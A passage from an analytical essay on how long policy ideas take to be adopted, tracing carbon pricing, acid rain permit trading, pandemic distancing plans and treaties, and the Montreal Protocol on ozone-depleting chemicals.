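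The economist William Nordhaus applied the idea to carbon in the 1970s. In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (Nordhaus 2019), which he wrote in 1975 and a journal republished in 2019, he looked for the cheapest way to limit carbon dioxide. He introduced the subject to more economists in *Economic growth and climate* (Nordhaus 1977). According to Aldy and Stavins, he then spent two years on the president's Council of Economic Advisers, so the idea had an advocate in government very early. But it was still far from a finished design. In *Thinking About Carbon Dioxide* (Nordhaus 1980), he wrote that nobody had yet tried to weigh the scientific and economic evidence to guide policy.

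Meanwhile, American regulators were trying out permits on other pollutants. Tietenberg, in *Tradable Permits and the Control of Air Pollution in the United States*, dates the first use for industrial air pollution to 1975. The Clean Air Act of 1970 barred new sources of pollution from areas that failed its standards. To allow growth there, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let a new plant open if an existing one cut 1.2 tons of emissions for every ton the new plant would add. In the 1980s, refineries traded allowances while the agency phased out leaded gasoline. These programs were narrow or temporary, but they gave officials practice with trading and helped permits pass Kingdon's test of technical feasibility.

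### Project 88 and the Clean Air Act

The first large permit market dealt with acid rain. Coal-burning power plants release sulfur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and can fall on lakes and forests hundreds of miles away. Before 1989, members of Congress introduced more than 70 bills on the problem, and none passed. President Reagan opposed new limits, and the coal regions disagreed about how to cut emissions. Since 1977, the law had required all new power plants to install scrubbers, devices that remove sulfur from smoke. The requirement protected mines in the East and Midwest, because a plant with a scrubber had little reason to buy low-sulfur coal from the West.

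In May 1988, two senators, John Heinz, a Republican, and Timothy Wirth, a Democrat, decided to present market-based environmental policies to that year's presidential candidates. In mid-June they hired an economist, Robert Stavins. He had a draft ready for reviewers in less than eight weeks because he could ask for short papers from people who had studied these questions for years. The senators released the report, called Project 88, in October. It had little effect on the campaign, and *Crossing the Aisle to Cleaner Air* (McCauley, Barron and Coleman 2008) says that it would count as a failure by its original purpose.

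Its influence came after the election. George H. W. Bush had promised to cut sulfur dioxide by "millions of tons", and a White House group of at most 15 people worked out his proposal in about four months. The group could draw on a federal research program that had spent $600 million studying acid rain in the 1980s, and on analysis that EPA staff had prepared because they expected the subject to come up. In March 1989, consultants estimated that conventional rules would cost utilities $6–7 billion a year and that even very limited trading would reduce this to $3.3 billion.

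Some EPA officials had already decided which equipment they wanted at each large plant. John Schmitz, a White House lawyer, recalled bringing Project 88 to his meetings with them as evidence that leading experts favored trading. Roger Porter, who ran the group, showed the report to Democrats who distrusted a Republican president's plan. One of the report's two sponsors was a Democrat, which made it politically safer for them to agree.

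The bill also offered something to most of the groups that could have blocked it. Environmental organizations got the 10-million-ton cut they had long demanded, with a permanent cap. Many of them still disliked trading, and their coalition debated censuring the Environmental Defense Fund, the one group that had promoted it. Producers of Western coal gained customers. Utilities received free permits worth about $2 billion a year, and legislators added extra permits for several states with dirty plants. Joe Goffman, a Senate aide, helped insert a clause that let the EPA shrink every allocation if the total exceeded the cap, and the total did exceed it by about 10%. The Senate passed its bill 89 to 11, and the House passed its own 401 to 21. Congress approved the final text in October 1990.

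It is hard to say how much of this Project 88 caused. McCauley and colleagues relied heavily on interviews with participants and worked in partnership with two Heinz family philanthropies. *Four Pathways of Power* (Conlan, Beam and Posner 2002), a general study of how American laws pass, also credits years of research and persuasion by economists. Stavins himself later attributed part of the success to chance, since supporters of trading happened to hold key positions.

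This policy window opened without any one disaster to trigger it. Acid rain did its damage slowly, and pressure built up through Canadian complaints, lawsuits by northeastern states and missed clean-air deadlines. Then voters elected a successor to Reagan, and George Mitchell, who badly wanted an acid rain law, replaced Robert Byrd of coal-producing West Virginia as Senate majority leader. This is evidence against Friedman's claim that only a crisis produces real change. Elections and legal deadlines can also create an opening for a finished design, and advocates usually know their dates in advance.

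### What became of the sulfur market

The permits became binding in 1995 for the dirtiest plants and in 2000 for nearly all the others. Power plants released 15.9 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2004, even though they generated 25% more electricity from coal. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, report that trading saved between 15% and 90% of the cost of conventional rules, depending on the comparison. Both had a stake in the program, since Stavins had directed Project 88 and Richard Schmalensee had helped prepare Bush's proposal. But they attribute about a third of the early reductions to railroad deregulation, which had made Western coal much cheaper to ship.

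The market later collapsed, although Congress never repealed the 1990 law that created it. That law gave the EPA no power to tighten the cap, so in 2005 the agency tried to do so through a new regulation. A federal court struck the regulation down on July 11, 2008, and the price of a permit fell from $315 to $115 that day. Later rules restricted trading between states, and at the 2012 auction a permit cost 56 cents. But emissions stayed low, because states and plants now faced their own limits.

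### Carbon taxes and permits in Europe

Finland introduced the first carbon tax in January 1990, at the equivalent of just over one euro per ton. Sweden and Norway followed in 1991. Finland had no climate disaster to respond to, but the low rate probably made the tax easier to accept.

A tax for the whole European Union proved much harder. In 1992, the European Commission proposed a combined tax on energy and carbon, starting at $3 per barrel of oil and rising to $10 by 2000. European tax laws need the consent of every member state, and Britain objected. The plan also depended on the United States, Japan and other rich countries taking similar measures. The Commission eventually withdrew the proposal.

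American diplomats brought the idea of tradable carbon permits to Europe. Wirth, who had left the Senate to become a climate negotiator, proposed trading in carbon dioxide and cited the acid rain program as a precedent. He recalled that the Europeans were "aghast at the idea", but they accepted trading as part of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrial countries. The United States then stayed out of the treaty, and the EU built the kind of carbon market American officials had argued for.

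Britain and Denmark set up national schemes first, and European environment ministers agreed on ground rules in December 2002, according to C2ES's *Emissions Trading in the U.S.* The EU adopted the law in October 2003, and its Emissions Trading System opened in January 2005. No single government could veto the law this time, because the EU treated permits as environmental policy, which a qualified majority could approve. Member states also gave away nearly all the early permits. The choice between a tax and permits therefore affected who could block the policy, as well as who paid.

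### Ready designs that failed in Congress

Like the European tax of 1992, two proposals in the United States were adoptable but failed. In February 1993, President Clinton proposed a tax closely related to a carbon tax, but based on the heat content of fuels, measured in British thermal units. The House passed it by 219 votes to 213, but senators from energy-producing states objected, and Congress settled for an extra 4.3 cents a gallon on motor fuel. In June 2009, the House passed a cap-and-trade bill for carbon dioxide by 219 votes to 212. The Senate abandoned its own version in July 2010.

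Schmalensee and Stavins blame the second failure largely on polarization. In 1990, 87% of House Republicans voted for the Clean Air Act amendments, but in 2009 only 4% voted for the carbon bill. Opponents called it "cap-and-tax", and President Obama's first budget may have helped them by including expected revenue from selling all the permits. Selling permits makes a cap cost firms as much as a tax, as in the two-firm example.

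Polarization can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats controlled both chambers in 1993 and 2009–10, and some of them resisted each time. Cost probably mattered more. The sulfur program covered one industry, cost at most about $2 billion a year, and let many plants comply by buying lower-sulfur coal. A carbon price raises the cost of nearly every fuel people use, and coal plants have no similarly easy way to comply. Another ten years of work by economists would have done little to change either problem.

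### Repeals in Australia and Canada

Australia's parliament passed a carbon price in 2011, which took effect in July 2012 at 23 Australian dollars per ton. Opposition leader Tony Abbott campaigned against the "carbon tax" and won the 2013 election. Parliament repealed the carbon price in July 2014.

Canada's federal charge on fuel began in 2019 and rose to 80 Canadian dollars per ton. The government set it to zero from April 2025, even though most of the money had gone back to households as rebates. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* reports that worldwide revenue from carbon taxes fell 20% in 2025, largely because of Canada's change. Canada kept its separate carbon price for large industrial emitters, which consumers don't see at the gas pump.

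Policies that experts design may be unusually easy to undo. Of the laws Conlan and colleagues examined, later Congresses overturned or substantially changed 72% of the expert-led ones within ten years, but only 25% of those that came out of bargaining among interest groups. The sample was small and did not include carbon prices, but a plausible explanation is that laws last longer when organized groups, such as owners of valuable permits, would lose something by their repeal. Australian and Canadian households, by contrast, often noticed the higher fuel prices more than the compensation.

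### Coverage and prices in 2026

Despite the repeals, carbon pricing has spread. The World Bank's *Direct Carbon Pricing Covers Nearly One Third of Global Emissions* (2026) counts 87 policies, seven more than a year earlier. Recent additions include trading systems in India, Japan and Vietnam. The 87 policies cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2010, carbon prices applied to 7% of carbon dioxide emissions, according to Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?*

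The average carbon price is nearly $21 per ton, about double its 2016 level. In Europe and Central Asia, it is $68. Permit trading has become more important than taxes, bringing in more than $80 billion of the $107 billion that governments collected from carbon pricing in 2025.

### Did carbon pricing take seventy years?

Hahn and Stavins (1991) wrote that Pigou had suggested corrective taxes "some seventy years ago". This is accurate for the general theory, and Finland introduced its carbon tax in 1990, 70 years after Pigou's 1920 book. But Pigou was not proposing to limit carbon dioxide, and no government of his time saw it as a problem. If the first public statement of an idea has to name the action, carbon pricing dates from Nordhaus's work in the 1970s, unless someone finds an earlier proposal.

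| Date | Carbon tax, Finland | Sulfur permits, United States | Carbon permits, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public statement | 1975 to 1977 | 1966, for air pollution in general | 1988 at the latest |
| Worked-out design | By January 1990 | July 1989 | October 2001 |
| Official consideration | By January 1990 | By early 1989 | March 2000 |
| Adoption | By January 1990 | October 1990 | October 2003 |
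| Entry into force | January 1990 | January 1995 | January 2005 |
| Lead time | At most 13 to 15 years | About 23 years | About 13 years |
| Waiting time | Uncertain | 15 months | 2 years |

The 1988 date for carbon permits comes from Project 88, which proposed market incentives for greenhouse gases as well as acid rain. By these dates, both forms of carbon pricing took about 15 years to go from first statement to adoption, and permits for air pollution took 24.

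The preparation took longer than fifteen years, because Nordhaus and the designers of the European market could borrow tools that others had spent decades developing. But seventy years is too high an estimate, since nobody was working on pollution taxes for much of that time. The length also depends on which government's adoption is counted. The US Congress has still not adopted a national carbon price, about fifty years after Nordhaus made his case there.

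## Pandemic plans, health regulations and the pandemic treaty

Health officials facing a new virus may have only weeks to act, while supporters of a carbon price can wait decades for a favorable legislature. The health officials therefore depend heavily on plans that already exist. American officials took 15 months to design a plan for slowing influenza, and states and cities first used it on a large scale 13 years later. Countries began revising their rules on reporting outbreaks in 1995 and finished in 2005, two years after the 2003 spread of SARS, a new respiratory disease. Work on a pandemic treaty began only during COVID-19, and no country can sign the treaty yet.

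### How to slow an epidemic without a vaccine

In 2005, American officials feared that H5N1, a bird flu that had killed at least half of the people known to have caught it, would start spreading easily between humans. A vaccine would take at least six months to make, and officials thought American factories might not be able to supply the whole population quickly until 2011. The government published a pandemic strategy and a health department plan that November. Richard Hatchett and Carter Mecher, two doctors working on pandemic policy at the White House, then looked for ways to slow the virus's spread until a vaccine arrived.

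They favored *layered* social distancing, which combines several partly effective measures, such as closing schools, banning gatherings and asking the households of sick people to stay home. Suppose each patient infects two others, and each of three measures independently prevents a quarter of infections. One measure cuts new infections per patient to 1.5, so the epidemic keeps growing, but all three together cut them to 2 × 0.75³, or about 0.84, and the epidemic shrinks.

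Robert Glass, a modeler at Sandia National Laboratories, came to the subject through his teenage daughter's science project. He simulated a town of 10,000 people and a virus about as contagious as the 1957 flu. In the simulation, closing the schools and keeping children and teenagers at home cut infections by more than 90%. Controlling more contagious viruses also required restricting contact among adults.

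Evidence from real epidemics was much less encouraging. In January 2006, a World Health Organization (WHO) writing group reviewed the 1918 influenza pandemic in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, National and Community Measures* and found no sign that distancing had dramatically reduced transmission. Influenza took hold in Lomé, in what is now Togo, even though officials had isolated patients, halted traffic, and closed schools and churches. But the group found no research on whether such measures had partly worked.

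To fill that gap, American officials asked a committee to review the computer models, which it did in the Institute of Medicine's *Modeling Community Containment for Pandemic Influenza* (2006). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also asked medical historians to study what American cities had done in 1918, according to the University of Michigan's *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions*.

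### Henderson's objections

D. A. Henderson, who had led WHO's campaign to eradicate smallpox, thought the planners trusted models too much. Late in 2006, he and three colleagues at a biosecurity center in Baltimore made their case in *Disease Mitigation Measures in the Control of Pandemic Influenza* (Inglesby, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2006). They pointed out that people with influenza can spread it for a day or two before they feel ill, and that some never have symptoms, so isolating the sick misses many infections. The models also relied on guesses about behavior, such as whether teenagers would stay home when their schools closed or spend the day together at the mall.

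Henderson and his colleagues also worried about the practical difficulties of quarantine and school closures. During the SARS outbreak, Toronto asked about 30,000 people to stay home because of fewer than 500 cases, and health workers had to win each family's cooperation and arrange its food. Schools might close for eight weeks, or for eight months if they stayed shut until the pandemic had left the whole country. Parents, including hospital workers, would miss work, and poor children would lose the school meals they relied on. About 59 million Americans had no paid sick leave. They concluded that communities cope best with an epidemic when officials disrupt normal life as little as possible.

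Inglesby and colleagues also noted that the federal plans listed possible measures without saying when to choose them or how to carry them out. A review of 49 state plans had found that few explicitly discussed using such measures. By that account, the idea still had no worked-out design at the end of 2006.

The CDC's *Interim Pre-Pandemic Planning Guidance*, published in February 2007, matched measures to five levels of pandemic severity and specified when each should start and how long it should last. In the worst pandemics, schools would close for up to 12 weeks. Fourteen federal agencies and various private groups cosponsored the document, according to CIDRAP News' *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007).

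### What American cities did in 1918

The main studies of the 1918 pandemic appeared after the guidance. In April 2007, Hatchett, Mecher and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch compared 19 kinds of measures in 17 cities. Peak weekly death rates were about 50% lower in the cities that acted early than in the others. Total excess deaths were only about 20% lower, and the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker, according to the abstract quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Public health interventions during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (2007).

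In a second study published at the same time, *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic* (2007), Martin Bootsma and Neil Ferguson fitted an epidemic model to data from 16 cities. They estimated that San Francisco, St. Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City had reduced transmission by up to 30–50%. But total deaths fell by only 10–30% in the most successful cities.

Both studies found a smaller effect on total deaths because people who had avoided infection were still vulnerable when the measures ended. Few cities kept the measures up for more than six weeks. "Largely they were just delaying the inevitable," Ferguson told Scientific American. Lipsitch thought the main benefit of delay was time to develop a vaccine. A pause in AI development would also raise the question of what people do with the time it gains.

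The historians' study, *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*, came out in August 2007 and was the largest. Markel, Lipman and colleagues covered 43 cities over 24 weeks, in which influenza and pneumonia caused 115,340 more deaths than usual. They measured each city's response time from the day its death rate reached twice the normal level to the day its first measure began. New York's response time is negative because the city acted before its death rate reached that level.

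| City | Response time, days | Peak weekly excess deaths per 100,000 | Total excess deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | 1 | 30.0 | 358.0 |
| Philadelphia | 8 | 249.7 | 748.4 |
| New York | −11 | 90.1 | 452.3 |
| Pittsburgh | 7 | 130.7 | 806.8 |
| Grand Rapids | 17 | 15.0 | 210.5 |
| St. Paul | 35 | 55.6 | 413.2 |

St. Louis and Philadelphia became the standard comparison for the theory that acting early reduced deaths in the 1918 flu pandemic. Philadelphia's peak death rate was eight times as high as St. Louis's, but its total death rate was only about twice as high. Other pairs of cities fit the theory badly. Grand Rapids waited 17 days to act and had the lowest total death rate of all 43 cities studied, while Pittsburgh acted after a week and had the highest.

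Across all the cities, response time was fairly loosely related to total deaths and to the height of the peak. The rank correlations were 0.37 and 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. Markel and colleagues found a much stronger correlation, −0.74, between response time and the delay before deaths peaked. This is partly because they counted the delay from the first measure, so acting earlier lengthens it even if deaths peak on the same day.

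It is also hard to tell how much the official measures contributed. Influenza reached Boston 19 days before it reached St. Louis, so St. Louis officials had more warning. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, objected that nobody knows what people in 1918 actually did, rather than what officials told them to do. Hatchett replied that the outcome mattered more than whether official measures or private caution had produced it. This is a weak answer for anyone deciding whether to make the measures compulsory, because an order is unnecessary for people who would stay home without one. Hatchett and Mecher were also testing a policy they had helped design.

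The 1918 studies addressed Henderson's doubts about effectiveness better than his worries about harm. *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not* (2022) later argued that the economic damage in 1918 came from the disease. But the most common policy, closing schools and banning gatherings at the same time, lasted a median of four weeks, so the 1918 experience is weak evidence about closures lasting months.

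### Did officials follow the plan in 2020?

The CDC tried the plan during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, advising affected schools to close, but withdrew the advice within days because most cases were mild. The agency updated its guidance in 2017. The United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on March 13, 2020. New York City closed its schools on March 16, and New York, New Jersey and Connecticut closed nonessential businesses by March 22. *Quantifying the importance and location of SARS-CoV-2 transmission events* estimates that people's contacts in the community fell from about seven to below two, and that within a week each patient was infecting fewer than one other person on average.

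People still disagree about whether this was the policy the planners had prepared. Galbadage and coauthors described the state shutdowns, which lasted about one to three months, as evidence-based practice. The published version of their study, *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes*, compared New York, Florida, Texas and California with those two cities in 1918. On the other side, the American Institute for Economic Research, a think tank that campaigned against lockdowns, republished the paper by Inglesby and colleagues as advice for managing later epidemics.

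The subtitle of the 2007 guidance, reproduced in Social Text, called for "Early, Targeted, Layered Use" of the measures. Officials in 2020 layered them, but their use was less early and much less targeted. New York closed its schools two weeks after its first confirmed case, when the virus was already spreading widely. The guidance relied on school closures, voluntary home quarantine and changes to working arrangements, and did not recommend closing most businesses or ordering healthy people to stay home. Many school districts also kept their buildings closed far longer than 12 weeks. The first steps of March 2020 followed the plan, but much of what came later went beyond it. Having a plan ready helped officials act within days, but its designers could not control how far others would take it.

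Distancing is more useful when a vaccine is on the way, and governments had built part of the system for supplying one before 2020. In an *advance purchase commitment*, buyers promise to pay for a vaccine that is not yet available, so that a company can expect to recover its costs. The economist Michael Kremer developed the idea around 2000, and in 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, scientists proposed a fund for vaccines that companies had little reason to develop. This led to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which opened in 2017. Hatchett became its chief executive that spring. By January 23, 2020, less than two weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, CEPI was funding work on COVID-19 vaccines, including Moderna's. Arrangements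 for sharing the doses were far less developed. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, recounts how rich countries bought most of the early supply and COVAX, the international purchasing scheme, fell short of its goal of fair distribution.

### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations are WHO's binding rules on how countries report and respond to diseases that could cross borders. By the 1990s, they required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In May 1995, the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states make decisions, asked for a revision. WHO circulated a draft in 1998 that would have required countries to report groups of symptoms instead of named diseases. Trials showed that this did not work well as a legal duty, and the revision then moved slowly.

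SARS showed the problem with a fixed list of diseases. The disease appeared in southern China in November 2002, and China did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003. The old regulations did not require it to, because a new disease could not be on the list. SARS killed almost 800 people before countries contained it in July 2003. WHO circulated a new draft of the regulations in January 2004, the Assembly adopted the final text in May 2005, and the regulations entered into force in June 2007.

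Countries now had to report an event within 24 hours of assessing it if it might become an international emergency. WHO could also act on information from other sources, such as news reports, and ask the government concerned to confirm it. The regulations have no penalties for violations, and most countries missed the 2012 deadline for building the required laboratories and surveillance systems.

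### The Pandemic Agreement

Charles Michel, the president of the European Council, called for a pandemic treaty in November 2020, and more than 20 national leaders backed the idea the following March. The World Health Assembly decided to negotiate one in December 2021. Negotiators had a full first draft in February 2023 and missed their original deadline in May 2024. On May 19, 2025, a committee approved the text by 124 votes to none. Eleven countries abstained, including Russia, Italy, Poland and Iran (IISD, *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*, 2025). The Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day. The United States, which was leaving WHO, did not take part.

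Negotiators reached that consensus by postponing the hardest question, which was how the planned system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing would work. Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to some of the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. In a pandemic, the target is 20% of their production, at least half of it donated. The details have to be settled in an annex, and the agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts that annex, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026).

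Several developing countries, especially in Africa, want a guarantee that they will receive products made from the data they share. European countries with large drug industries warn that compulsory sharing could discourage research. Free Malaysia Today's *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026) quotes South Africa's delegate as saying "a hollow annex is worse than no annex".

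African countries have proposed that pathogen samples and data stay under national or regional control. A manufacturer would have to accept a national or regional access agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using the samples or data. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports the objection that companies may be able to get genetic sequences elsewhere. If so, countries that supply pathogens have little to bargain with, which helps explain why they want access and benefits settled together.

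This dispute is older than COVID-19. In 2007, Indonesia withheld bird flu samples because it expected its people to be unable to afford vaccines made from them. WHO's members took until 2011 to agree on a sharing system, and it covered only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic.

The annex talks began in July 2025, and in May 2026 the Assembly extended them for up to a year. Progress was slow in September, when some delegations saw no reason to rush, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). On November 13, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The target for finishing the annex is now May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

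The agreement then needs 60 ratifications and has none so far, because no country can sign it. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired an independent review of the COVID-19 response, said in May 2026 that entry into force could be two to three years away.

### Why COVID-19 produced less than SARS

Countries adopted new health regulations 26 months after WHO's global alert about SARS. They took 64 months to adopt the Pandemic Agreement after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency, even though COVID-19 killed far more people. Official counts put deaths from COVID-19 at more than 7 million, and Chatham House, a London think tank, cites estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths.

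| Date | Layered distancing, United States | Revised health regulations | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public statement | November 2005 | May 1995 | November 2020 |
| Worked-out design | February 2007 | 1998, or January 2004 on a strict reading | February 2023, without a finished annex |
| Official consideration | November 2005 | May 1995 | December 2021 |
| Adoption | March 2020, by states and cities | May 2005 | May 2025 |
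| Entry into force | March 2020 | June 2007 | Still pending in December 2026 |
| Lead time | 15 months | About 3 years, or almost 9 | 2 years 3 months |
| Waiting time | 13 years | About 7 years, or 16 months | 2 years 3 months |

The treaty was faster when counted from the first public statement, taking four and a half years against ten for the regulations. The regulations came sooner after the crisis because countries had already spent eight years on them when SARS appeared, while the treaty was first proposed after the pandemic had started. The treaty's first full draft was ready only three months before WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over, so most of the bargaining took place as attention faded.

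Countries also had to agree to more in the treaty than in the 2005 revision, which had already dealt with much of the easier part. After SARS, the main demand was for information, which costs a government relatively little to provide, although reporting an outbreak can hurt trade and tourism. COVID-19 showed that countries also needed a way to share scarce vaccines, and any such system takes doses or money from some countries to benefit others.

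A third reason is the legal form. WHO's regulations bind every member that does not opt out by a deadline, while a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. After COVID-19, WHO's members negotiated changes to the health regulations as well as a treaty. They adopted the changes in June 2024, and these took effect in September 2025 for the countries that had not rejected them. The United States rejected them. Countries therefore produced binding rules much sooner by amending an existing instrument than by negotiating a new one.

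Chatham House puts more weight on politics, including the dispute over the virus's origin, WHO's lack of enforcement powers and governments' competition for vaccines. Competition for vaccines fits the record best, because a similar issue still divides negotiators over the annex. The dispute over origins damaged relations between the United States and China, but it probably explains less of the current delay. China had also concealed the early spread of SARS, yet countries agreed on new rules two years later.

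## Treaties drafted early for the ozone layer and nuclear accidents

Diplomats had no draft of a pandemic treaty when COVID-19 arrived, but they had more to work from in two cases from the 1980s. Governments had been negotiating over the ozone layer for three years when scientists reported a hole in it in 1985, and in 1987 they agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. Experts from many countries had written guidelines for nuclear emergencies before the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and within five months governments adopted two binding conventions on the same subjects.

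### From a hypothesis to the Vienna Convention

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap chemicals that don't catch fire or poison people. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronic parts. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone when Molina and Rowland made their proposal.

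Americans acted on the theory anyway. In 1975, a federal task force recommended restricting CFCs if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger, and Johnson Wax announced it would stop using them in its spray cans. In 1977, Congress let regulators act without proof against any substance they could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer, according to *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005), Senate testimony by the chief American negotiator. The market for CFC sprays had largely collapsed by the time a federal ban took effect (Benedick 2005). European governments rejected such a ban. American producers lost 20% of the world market because of the restrictions at home, according to an estimate reported in *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997).

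Pressure for further rules then faded. The Academy had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, but by 1983 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%. The Reagan administration also disliked new regulation.

In April 1983, during international talks under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed banning CFCs in aerosols and limiting their other uses. The United States, which already had an aerosol ban, came to support that part of the proposal. The European Community, whose factories had capacity to spare, preferred a cap on production capacity, so each side favored a measure that would require little change from it. In March 1985, governments settled for the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and cooperation but set no limits. They also asked UNEP to continue work on a protocol with limits, to be ready by 1987.

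### How much did the ozone hole matter?

Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station in early spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. The talks and the plan for a protocol came before this discovery. The usual account, which IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* repeats, omits them and begins with people learning of the hole, after which their leaders acted together.

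The negotiators remember the hole's influence differently. Benedick told the Senate that most scientists treated it as an anomaly during the talks, because it didn't fit their models and might have had natural causes. He described the treaty as preventive action based on theory. But Robert Reinstein, who negotiated several of its main articles for the United States, called the hole "one of the big events affecting the negotiations" in an oral history published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections.

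The two accounts are compatible if the hole brought attention but little usable evidence. Maxwell and Briscoe reach this conclusion, calling the hole "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". Benedick had some reason to play the hole down, since a treaty based on theory makes its negotiators look more farsighted. But his account is supported by a statement from September 1986, in which the American chemical company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, endorsed an international limit without mentioning Antarctica. DuPont pointed out that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years. It said it supported a limit because CFC production was growing again and nobody could specify a safe rate of growth.

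In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC use, before scientists had confirmed what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Researchers were still flying instruments over Antarctica while diplomats finished the treaty. In March 1988, an international panel confirmed that CFCs and related chemicals had caused the hole, and it also found ozone losses over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC use. The hole probably made the first treaty easier to reach, but the evidence about its cause had a clearer effect on the phaseout.

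### How the Montreal Protocol works

The protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used to fight fires. Industrial countries had to freeze their CFC use at its 1986 level, then cut it in steps to half that level. *Climate Change Negotiations* (The Foreign Service Journal, 2010) gives 1999 as the deadline for reaching half.

Negotiators spent months debating how to measure the cuts. The Europeans wanted to limit production alone, while the Americans wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The choice mattered a great deal because Europe exported about 40% of what it made. Suppose Europe makes 100 tons, uses 60 and exports 40. If a treaty halves production, European factories can stop exporting and sell all 50 tons at home. European customers then lose a sixth of their supply, and foreign customers lose all of theirs. If the treaty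 halves consumption instead, Europeans have to manage with 30 tons.

Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend at the European Commission worked out a compromise that would limit both. Neither man's instructions allowed him to propose it, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do so.

Countries also had a commercial reason to join. Members had to stop trading the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and could later restrict imports of products containing them. Without these restrictions, a Korean company could have kept making refrigerators with CFCs and undersold American companies that had switched to costlier substitutes. A country that stayed out but followed the same limits was exempt. Reinstein recalled that members never had to use the restrictions against anyone.

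Developing countries had a ten-year grace period as long as their use of the chemicals per person stayed low. This wasn't enough for China and India. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early on that a "rich man's problem" needed a "rich man's solution", and the two countries joined only after governments agreed in 1990 on a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change.

The protocol also provided for regular reviews by panels of scientists and technical experts. After a review, members can speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list. They try for consensus first but can decide by vote, and the faster schedule binds every member without new ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment that countries must ratify. Governments could therefore start with a treaty too weak for the problem and strengthen it as they learned more. The list has grown from 8 chemicals to more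 than 90. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), the protocol has ended 99% of world production of these substances.

### DuPont and the substitutes

DuPont spent about $70 million on CFC substitutes in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). By 1980, it had identified several compounds that might work, but it then stopped funding the research. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. In its 1986 statement, the company estimated that it could supply substitutes in volume in about five years if it had an incentive. DuPont had promising chemicals when it endorsed a treaty, but it still had to test their safety and build the factories.

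Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company expected to profit from replacing CFCs. The two most common CFCs earned little, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few competitors could make them. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the increase, because the chemical was a small part of the price.

Profit alone doesn't explain DuPont's timing, since the company could have made the same calculation in 1980. By 1986, its managers thought strict American regulation was coming. They had already seen what happened when the United States restricted CFCs and Europe didn't, and a treaty would bind their European competitors too. DuPont's own scientists had also concluded that growing production would deplete ozone under almost every scenario they tested.

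DuPont's support had limits. It first proposed to restrict the growth of emissions, and it wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while American regulators wanted 10. It did not announce that it would stop making CFCs until March 1988, after the panel's report. Still, an industry coalition that included DuPont had accepted international controls three months before formal talks on the protocol opened, which removed a powerful opponent in Washington.

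### The Kigali Amendment

Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. Companies were competing to produce them by the late 1980s, and Falkner finds that industry and officials largely ignored warnings that governments might restrict HFCs as well.

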